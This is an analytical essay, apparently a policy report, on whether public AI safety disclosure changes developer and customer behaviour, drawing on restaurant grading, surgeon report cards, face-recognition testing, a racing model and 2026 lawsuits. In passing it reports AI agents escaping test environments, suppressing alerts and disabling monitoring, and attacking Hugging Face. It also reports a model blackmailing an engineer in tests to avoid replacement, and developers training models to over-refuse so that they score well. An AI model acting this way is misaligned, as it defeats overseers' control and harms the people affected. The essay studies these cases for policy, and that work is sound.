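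In an August 2026 survey by JWS Research, cited by The Straits Times, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk, 17% saw it as an opportunity and 28% were conflicted. The survey took place before Albanese made the Medicare breach public, so it could serve as a baseline for a later survey. But a fall in trust between the two would measure how people reacted to the break-in, not whether they read safety reports or believe them.

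In December 2025 the White House budget office, concerned mainly with political bias, told American federal agencies to request basic information from sellers of large language models, including a model card or system card. Such a rule gives developers a reason to have a card, but a card full of bad results can still satisfy the request unless the agency reads it and compares it with a rival's.

DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store in January 2025. Within days, researchers at Cisco reported that the model behind it had failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench. Australia, Italy and Taiwan soon restricted the app in various ways, but they cited data protection and security. Those governments acted on a danger to their own data and citizens, which fits the earlier point that customers protect themselves first.

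### Restaurants and the missing salmonella

Researchers have studied published quality scores in other fields for decades, and the most famous case is restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles. County inspectors had long scored restaurants for hygiene, but few diners saw the scores. In January 1998 the county began issuing cards with a grade of A, B or C for restaurants to display in their windows.

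In 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores had risen, restaurants' revenue had become more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20% compared with the rest of California. They argued that customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall, so restaurants must have become cleaner. For years supporters of disclosure cited the study as proof that a simple public grade could protect people from harm.

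In 2019 Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reanalyzed the illness figures with more data. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before Los Angeles began grading. If a county normally has 100 cases a year, has 125 in an outbreak year, and returns to 100 after introducing grades, cases have fallen by 20% even though the grades had no effect.

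Ho and his co-authors ran the same analysis on other Southern California counties, none of which had changed its grading. They found the same apparent effect there, which is strong evidence that the outbreak, not the cards, produced the original result. This removes the best reason to think that grades kept people out of hospital, though diners may still have paid attention to them. The rise in inspection scores is weaker evidence, because an inspector may hesitate to take away a restaurant's A over one point.

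AI disclosure rules could easily produce the same illusion. Governments tend to pass such rules after a bad year, and the next year will often be better by chance. If Australia's reporting duty starts in 2027 and fewer agents break into websites that year, supporters will be tempted to credit the duty. They would need to check whether break-ins also fell in countries without such a duty.

### Surgeons and the patients they turned away

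Published scores can also do harm. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery, by hospital and by surgeon. The states adjusted the rates for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses. A hospital can therefore improve its published rate by refusing the patients most likely to die. The numbers below are invented.

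| | Operates on everyone | Turns away the 20 sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among 100 ordinary patients | 2 | 2 |
| Deaths among 20 very sick patients | 3, after surgery | 5, without surgery |
| Published death rate | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Total deaths | 5 | 7 |

Counting only surgery patients would make the hospital falsely appear twice as safe. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite avoided this mistake in a 2003 study by following everyone who had a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. They used records from Medicare, the American program that insures older people, to compare the two states with others before and after publication. They judged how sick patients had been beforehand by hospital spending on each patient in the previous year.

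In New York and Pennsylvania, the patients who got surgery became healthier relative to heart attack patients in general, so providers had been choosing easier cases. Patients and hospitals also became better matched, which was a benefit. Overall, though, care cost more and results got worse, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and his co-authors concluded that the report cards had done harm, at least in the short run.

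In 2004, David Cutler and two colleagues reported more favorable results from the New York scheme. Hospitals that the state had flagged for high death rates lost patients and later improved. The studies can both be right, since a hospital can improve its surgery and become choosier about its patients in the same year.

An AI developer can choose its tests more freely than a surgeon can choose patients. A company that wants a low published violation rate can leave out the hardest attacks, or train its model to refuse anything that sounds risky. Benchmarks such as Fortress guard against the second tactic by also counting the harmless requests a model refuses, an approach similar to the one Dranove and his co-authors took.

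### Face recognition and the institute that tests it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run public tests of face-recognition software since 2000. Truong and colleagues describe how it tests every company's software on the same images under the same conditions, publishes detailed results, and keeps the images secret, often even after the test has ended.

In 2018 the institute reported that the best software failed to find the right person in 0.2% of searches, down from 4% in 2014. It attributed the gain mostly to a new type of neural network that was transforming image software everywhere in those years, so publication explains little of the improvement. The tests did let buyers see which companies had adopted the new methods successfully. Government agencies were among the main buyers, and they had good reason to care about errors.

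The institute's work also shows the limits of Gender Shades' success. In 2019 the institute tested 189 programs on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Police and border officials use face matching far more than software that guesses gender, so the improvements after Gender Shades had not extended to the errors most likely to lead to an arrest.

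### What AI shares with the successes

Independent testers ran the face-analysis and face-recognition tests, but AI safety mostly lacks such testers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and finds that developers did 68% of them internally. In some of the others, a developer funded the evaluator. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders examine AI less rigorously than they examine consumer products, company accounts or the food supply.

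The testers also repeated their tests. Microsoft knew in 2018 that someone could run the Gender Shades test again, and the standards institute tests new software as companies submit it. An AI finding, by contrast, often concerns a model that the developer will replace within months. By the time anyone checks, the developer can say that the old model is gone, and the evaluator may not have the time or money to test the new one. Casper and his co-authors had to search for company statements partly because nobody had routinely repeated the tests.

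The engineers also knew how to fix the fault, which helped. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all said better training data was part of the fix, and the named companies reduced their errors on darker-skinned women without making the products worse overall. Some AI safety faults also have a known fix. If a model gives instructions for a known poison, for example, its developer can train it to refuse. But nobody yet has a reliable way to stop a capable agent from exploiting loopholes, or even to confirm that it has stopped. Publishing a bad result on a test for this behavior may lead to more work on the problem, or only to a model that behaves well on the test.

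Finally, a buyer could see the fault and had some reason to care. A face-recognition customer, for example, can measure wrong matches. Disclosure therefore seems most likely to work for visible faults in products that outsiders can test repeatedly, such as weak safeguards against hijacking. Catastrophic risks give customers much less reason to act, so published results about them will probably change behavior only if a regulator has the power to respond.

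### Evidence that would settle the question

The most direct test would compare release decisions before and after a reporting duty takes effect. For each model, a researcher would want to know the planned release date, the dates and results of the main safety tests, and whether the developer then released the model, delayed it, added a safeguard or dropped it. Outsiders now hear of such decisions mostly when a company chooses to mention them, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

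Even with full records, researchers would have few releases to compare. Suppose developers delay 10% of releases for safety reasons without the duty and 20% with it. A researcher would need about 200 releases from each period to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If eight companies each release four major models a year, each period would have to last more than six years, and models would differ so much between the two periods that the comparison would be doubtful.

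California's law is also hard to study because it took effect in the same year as the Hugging Face attack, which could itself explain any rise in caution during 2026. Most large developers sell in California, so there is no obvious group of comparable companies outside the law. A researcher could instead compare how one company handles different risks. If its safeguards improved faster for the catastrophic risks it must report than for harms it doesn't have to report, such as bad medical advice, the law would be a plausible cause.

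Outside findings would give a quicker answer, because there are more of them. Evaluators could agree to tell the developer about every fault immediately, publish a randomly chosen half right away, and hold back the rest for 90 days, a delay already common in computer security. They would leave out anything too dangerous to publish. After 90 days they would repeat every test. If developers had fixed 60% of the published faults and 40% of the others, the difference would be due to publication. The evaluators would need about 200 findings in total, slightly more than the 179 significant ones that Casper and his co-authors found in three and a half years, so several evaluators would have to pool their work. Repeating the tests would also reveal unannounced fixes, which the Belfer study could not count.

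Customers would be the easiest group to study. The large cloud companies sell models from many developers on one page, with prices and capability scores. One of them could show an independent safety grade for each model to half of its customers, chosen at random, and see whether they bought different models than the other half. This would take only a few weeks of sales data, but the company would have to be willing to annoy the developers with the worst grades.

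## Does disclosure make developers compete on safety?

Both customers and rival developers read safety reports, and the rivals may feel they have to match what they read. This is the hope behind the "race to the top". But a developer can also learn from a report that a rival is catching up or has relaxed its safeguards, which gives the developer a reason to cut corners.

Safety frameworks are the best record of how developers respond to one another. They are public and dated, and each version shows what a company was willing to promise at the time.

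### How safety frameworks spread

METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The table shows when four other large developers followed. The last column gives the dates when companies began to compare their safeguards with their rivals', taken from *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025).

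| Developer | First framework | Months after Anthropic's | First broad comparison with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | – | October 2024 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | April 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | February 2025 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | February 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (final) | 17, 23 | None identified |

OpenAI followed Anthropic quickly, which fits a race to the top. Meta took 17 months, publishing its framework in February 2025, just as its Seoul promise fell due. Amazon and Microsoft had made the same promise and also published their first frameworks that month. The timing of these three fits the deadline better than a race to the top, since companies responding mainly to Anthropic would have had no reason to wait until then.

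The later frameworks were not generally stricter. METR checked the twelve frameworks in force in December 2025 for nine elements, such as capability thresholds and conditions for halting development. The three earliest, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all nine. Among the later frameworks, only those from Meta, G42 and Microsoft did. xAI's had no conditions for halting development, and Cohere's had only four of the nine elements. METR recorded whether an element was present and did not grade its strength.

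Some later frameworks went further than Anthropic's on particular points. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework set thresholds for harmful manipulation and misalignment, which METR did not list among the threats Anthropic's framework covered. xAI set numerical limits, which most companies avoided, but at least one of these limits was lenient. Its August 2025 framework allowed xAI to deploy a model that was dishonest in just under half the cases on the MASK honesty benchmark.

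Developers have copied each other much faster since then. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and within days OpenAI promised the same. But the agreements OpenAI signed in November gave its evaluators less freedom than Anthropic had given METR in October. Matching a rival's announcement is easy, so the speed of copying is a poor measure of competition on safety unless someone also compares the terms.

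### The pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers described the weakened pause pledges of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute has long campaigned for tough action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns, but readers can compare the old and new frameworks to check that the pledges became weaker.

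Anthropic's change matters most because supporters of the race to the top often cite its framework. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that it dropped the pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The version that weakened these commitments also introduced regular risk reports and safety roadmaps, which increased Anthropic's disclosure about its risks.

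One argument for the change is that a pause by a careful developer may make the world less safe if a careless one takes its place at the frontier. Many people at the companies accept that reasoning. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a petition asking Washington to support an international way of slowing AI development. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said no company could risk slowing down alone.

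OpenAI has since shown that a company can slow down alone for a while. It paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, and it scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after bad test results. These decisions show that competition does not always override safety, but they are not evidence that OpenAI was competing to be safer.

### Clauses tied to rivals

Other developers also take competitors into account, as Anthropic does in its lead condition. Williams and colleagues found that in at least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025, developers measured risk partly against competitors' models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so explicitly. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon did so less directly, for example by asking how much a model added to what other available tools could do.

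Anthropic's first framework allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though it would also press the American government to regulate. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, promising to announce any loosening publicly, to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and to relax them only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might adopt some protocols only if others adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but could still adjust its security levels if other public models were equally capable and less secure.

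The six companies' comparisons with rivals all appeared within about seven months. The order in which they appeared does not prove that the companies copied one another, but companies that influence each other to adopt safeguards can also influence each other to adopt exceptions to them.

The reasoning behind these clauses is most convincing for misuse. If a criminal can already get help from one model, a second company that refuses the same request may prevent nothing and lose customers. The reasoning is much weaker for harm that grows with the number of users. For example, two chatbots might each have 100 million users, with one giving harmful medical advice to 100 people a year and the other to 300. If the safer company relaxes its safeguards to match its rival, the total rises from 400 to 600.

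Small changes can also accumulate. If six companies in turn each accept 10% more risk than the last, the sixth model is 77% riskier than the original. Williams and colleagues also warn that risk could rise suddenly if a single company weakens its safeguards and several others invoke their clauses at once. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

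A company that wants to use such a clause has to judge its rival's model and safeguards partly from what the rival has published, so partial disclosure can mislead it. For example, a developer might publish a high score on a test of hacking ability but keep its monitoring system secret so that attackers cannot study it. A rival could wrongly conclude that the model is dangerous and poorly protected, and relax its own safeguards. The rival would not have had that reason if the developer had let a trusted evaluator confirm that its safeguards were strong.

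### A race between two teams

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

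A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, and every team gets 0 after a disaster. If another team wins safely, each losing team gets 1 minus its "enmity". An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's ability. The leader is ahead by 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the follower can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − 0.3, and can then expect a payoff of about *s* − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, it can expect 0.5 × *s*. Overtaking is therefore better when

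*s* − 0.3 > 0.5*s*, or *s* > 0.6.

The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 to keep the follower from overtaking it, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of only 0.05, its safety level would be 0.1 and the chance of disaster would be 90%. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.25, the leader could be completely safe without being overtaken.

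Anthropic's revised policy follows a similar logic, since it makes a pause depend on having a significant lead. The model also suggests that a public score showing two developers level could be dangerous, because each would know that it could lose the race after even a small delay. Many safety results are scores of this kind. A test of whether an AI system can find security flaws or solve virology problems measures a danger, but rivals can also use the result to judge how capable the system is.

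Armstrong and colleagues concluded that danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities and their own. The two-team case supports this only in part. The table uses an enmity of 0.5 and abilities drawn evenly from either a narrow range (0 to 0.5) or a wide one (0 to 2). In the narrow range, a team can make up for any lack of skill by skimping on safety, but skill matters more in the wide one.

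| What the teams know | Chance of disaster, narrow range | Chance of disaster, wide range |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own ability | 78% | 19% |
| Both teams' abilities | 67% | 23% |

In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's abilities, including their own, because each can only judge how much a small speed gain would help against an average opponent. Real developers test their own models, so they already know their own abilities, as in the second row. Publishing everyone's abilities moves them to the third row. In the wide range, this raises the danger slightly because teams learn that some races are close. In the narrow range, it reduces the danger because a team with a comfortable lead can see that it has time to be careful. The model therefore gives no general reason to keep capability results secret from rivals.

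### Publishing safety as well as ability

The teams in this model choose their safety levels at the same time. A small change to the example shows what happens if one team can announce its level first.

Nothing changes if the leader announces its safety level first. It knows that the follower will overtake if the leader's level is above 0.6, so it announces 0.6. But if the follower goes first and binds itself to a level of at least 0.8, the leader can choose 1 and still win. The chance of disaster then falls from 40% to zero, the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.6 to 1, and the follower's rises from 0.3 to 0.5.

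The follower gains from its promise only if the leader believes it, but the follower has a strong incentive to break it. Once the leader has chosen full safety, the follower could lower its safety level to just below 0.7, win the race and expect a payoff of almost 0.7 instead of 0.5. A leader that foresees this will ignore the promise and stay at 0.6. So publishing a safety level reduces the danger only if the follower cannot quietly abandon it, which requires enforcement and outsiders who can check.

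In this example, the leader most needs to know about the safety of the developer just behind it. The leading American companies may therefore gain less from reading one another's risk reports than from credible evidence about companies that disclose less, such as xAI or DeepSeek. A framework that a developer can rewrite at any time does not provide that evidence. California's SB 53 helps somewhat by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks and explain material changes, but they can still make those changes.

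The model omits much that favors safety, since its teams race only once and have no customers, regulators or reputation to consider. A real developer that causes a small accident has to answer to its customers and employees. But reputation helps least with the catastrophic risks the model describes, because customers have little reason to pay for protection against them.

### The developer that looks hardest

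A developer may also avoid competing on safety because reporting the problems it finds can hurt its reputation. Suppose that two companies' agents each break out of their test environments once in every 100,000 runs. The first company checks 8 million runs and reports 80 escapes. The second checks 500,000 and reports five. The first company would get much worse headlines because it checked more runs, even though the agents are equally dangerous.

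Anthropic had a similar experience in May 2025, when its system card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model learned from invented emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the replacement shared its values. News reports around the world led with the blackmail, though Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options.

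A month later, Anthropic ran a related test on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in about 80%. Anthropic had therefore drawn the first headlines more because it ran the test and published the result than because its model was unusually dangerous. People still cite the findings as a warning about the whole industry. In July 2026, the Berkeley professor Stuart Russell told a United Nations conference that AI systems were "blackmailing, deceiving, launching nuclear weapons in tests", as Axios reported.

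Anthropic seems to have suffered little commercial damage from its disclosure. The company says its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. This suggests that business customers did not punish it heavily for a frightening result in an artificial test. It doesn't show that candor helped, since sales might have grown even faster without the headlines. The penalty could be larger for a company that reports a real accident, or one whose customers are mostly consumers.

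### Why a duty to publish can reduce testing

A developer that expects punishment for bad results may choose not to look for them. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that once a company has information about a product's risks, a duty to disclose is better for customers because they can use the information. But companies gather more information when disclosure is voluntary, since they can withhold results they dislike, so voluntary disclosure can be better overall.

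Suppose that half of all models are sound and worth 100 to customers, and half have a serious fault and are worth 40. A test costs 2 and shows which kind a model is.

| | Developers must publish any result | Developers may keep results secret |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings if the developer tests | 68 | 68 |
| Earnings if it does not test | 70 | 40 |

Under the duty to publish, customers know that a silent developer has not tested, so they pay 70, the average value of an untested model. A developer that tests earns either 100 or 40, for an average of 68 after subtracting the cost of the test. Developers therefore earn more by not testing, and customers learn nothing.

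When publication is optional, customers cannot distinguish an untested model from one that failed. A developer that tests can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so all developers want to test. Customers who understand this assume that a developer that publishes nothing is hiding a failure and pay it only 40, as in the unravelling argument. Testing still earns 68 on average, much more than the 40 a developer gets without testing. If customers ignored the missing result and kept paying 70, developers would still test, but the public would never hear about the failures.

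The result changes if the developer can repair the fault. If a repair costs 10 and makes a faulty model worth 100, the developer earns 93 on average by testing, even when it must publish, so it will test. A duty to publish is therefore most likely to discourage tests for problems that nobody knows how to fix. These include some of the most serious problems, such as a capable agent deceiving its supervisors.

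Polinsky and Shavell found the same conflict when a company has to pay only for harm caused by its negligence. Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careful, so it gains nothing by hiding a risk and the disclosure rule makes no difference. This remedy would work for ordinary accidents but not for a catastrophe so large that the company could not pay.

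### What California took from OpenAI's own reports

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. He accused it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or obstructs a whole community. The suit concerns the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which OpenAI's agents acted without authorization. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the claims.

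The complaint relies partly on what OpenAI disclosed. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in a public statement quoted in AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's figure covers losses of control of any kind, which need not have been cyberattacks.

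Two of OpenAI's public reports also appear in the complaint, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it reported that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Researchers elsewhere can use both findings to improve their own monitoring, but Bonta used them as evidence that OpenAI's products were dangerous and its assurances deceptive.

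In the complaint, Bonta also faults OpenAI for withholding information. He alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and answered subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. He also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The attack became public because Hugging Face disclosed it. So the state would probably have had a case, though a weaker one, even if OpenAI had never published a report.

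The suit's two claims create different incentives. Under the claim about misleading statements, a company can be liable for falsely saying that it tests models under strict control. This encourages candor about weaknesses, because a developer that had warned the public that its test environment might leak would have been in a stronger position. The nuisance claim depends more on the danger and how foreseeable it was. To help show that OpenAI knew the risk, the complaint cites its warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade. A lawyer who read only that part might advise a client to write fewer warnings.

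OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab had identified. He has a point that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, since Anthropic also disclosed that its models had broken into outside organizations. But no other developer is known to have lost control of hundreds of agents in a single attack, so the state could reasonably start with OpenAI.

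The fines may matter less than the precedent. California is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than OpenAI says it spends in a day on its incident review. The court could count many more violations if it treated every misleading statement separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests, and either could be far more expensive.

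Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other groups filed their own case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says the companies have been "frank" about the dangers, and uses their statements against them. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes very badly. It also cites a warning in Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. American securities law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, so Anthropic could not safely have omitted the warning.

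Most of those quotations are predictions, and the complaint would be nearly as strong if the companies had never published a test result. It also names all five developers, including SpaceX, whose AI arm has published less about safety than Anthropic or OpenAI. A suit like this reduces the advantage of staying quiet, but California's suit could increase it, because a developer that never searches its records would have no count like the 80 to report.

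### Rules that would reward looking

A duty to test would solve much of the problem in the earlier example. If every developer had to pay the 2 and run the test, none could earn 70 by remaining ignorant. Current American rules impose this duty only partly. Under SB 53, a company has to run any test it promises in its framework, but it can promise fewer in the next version. The European code requires companies to evaluate models that pose systemic risks, which makes it harder for them to remain ignorant.

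Every frontier developer should have the same duty. In the racing model, a rule that binds only the leader forces it to choose between obeying the rule and staying ahead. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, a leader required to meet a safety level of 0.9 would lose to a follower at just below 0.6, so the winner would be slightly less safe than without the rule. If the 0.9 minimum applied to both, the leader would win at 0.9 or above. Chinese developers are the obvious gap in any American or European rule, and the country-by-country approach to disclosure does not yet close it.

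Lawmakers could also give companies credit for finding their own faults. The US Environmental Protection Agency has done this since 1995. If a company discovers a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it promptly and corrects it, the agency can waive the part of the fine that reflects the seriousness of the violation. It can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule. Australia's planned protection for AI companies that report incidents in time would follow a similar principle.

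California evidence law already bars an injured party from using a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make things safer. The rule generally does not cover the test that revealed the fault. Lawmakers could extend it to safety evaluations that a developer runs before release, reports on time and acts on. They should exclude any developer that finds a serious fault and releases the model without fixing it, or a company could gain immunity just by testing.

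The RAISE Act provides a modest version of this protection by exempting deception that an evaluation was designed to provoke. This keeps some worrying results from the state, but it lets developers run such evaluations without having to report an incident every time the model misbehaves.

Developers could easily make their public figures fairer. A developer that reports 80 losses of control should also report how many runs it examined, how it searched them, and how serious each case was. Readers could then tell that the careful company in the earlier example was no worse than its rival, and they would have reason to ask the rival why it had examined so few runs.

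### What the next revisions could reveal

Researchers can test these arguments with documents that developers already publish. They could label each change to a safety framework as stricter or looser, without knowing which company made it, and then record what the other companies did over the next six months. If rivals tended to follow stricter changes with stricter changes, that would support the race-to-the-top argument. If they mostly matched looser changes, much of the suspicion about clauses tied to competitors would be justified.

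An incident or a new law could lead every company to make similar changes at the same time, so researchers would have to look at the reasons the companies gave. OpenAI has promised to say publicly if it ever relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, which would make that case easy to identify. The absence of an announcement would not prove much, since a company could relax its safeguards and give a different reason.

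The lawsuits' effect should be visible in system cards. OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside assessors on the day California sued, so its cards and assessment terms up to that date provide a baseline. If its 2027 cards cover fewer tests for loss of control, or describe failures more vaguely, the legal risk of disclosing failures will be a likely cause. Researchers should count the tests as well as the bad results, because fewer bad results alone could mean that the models had improved.
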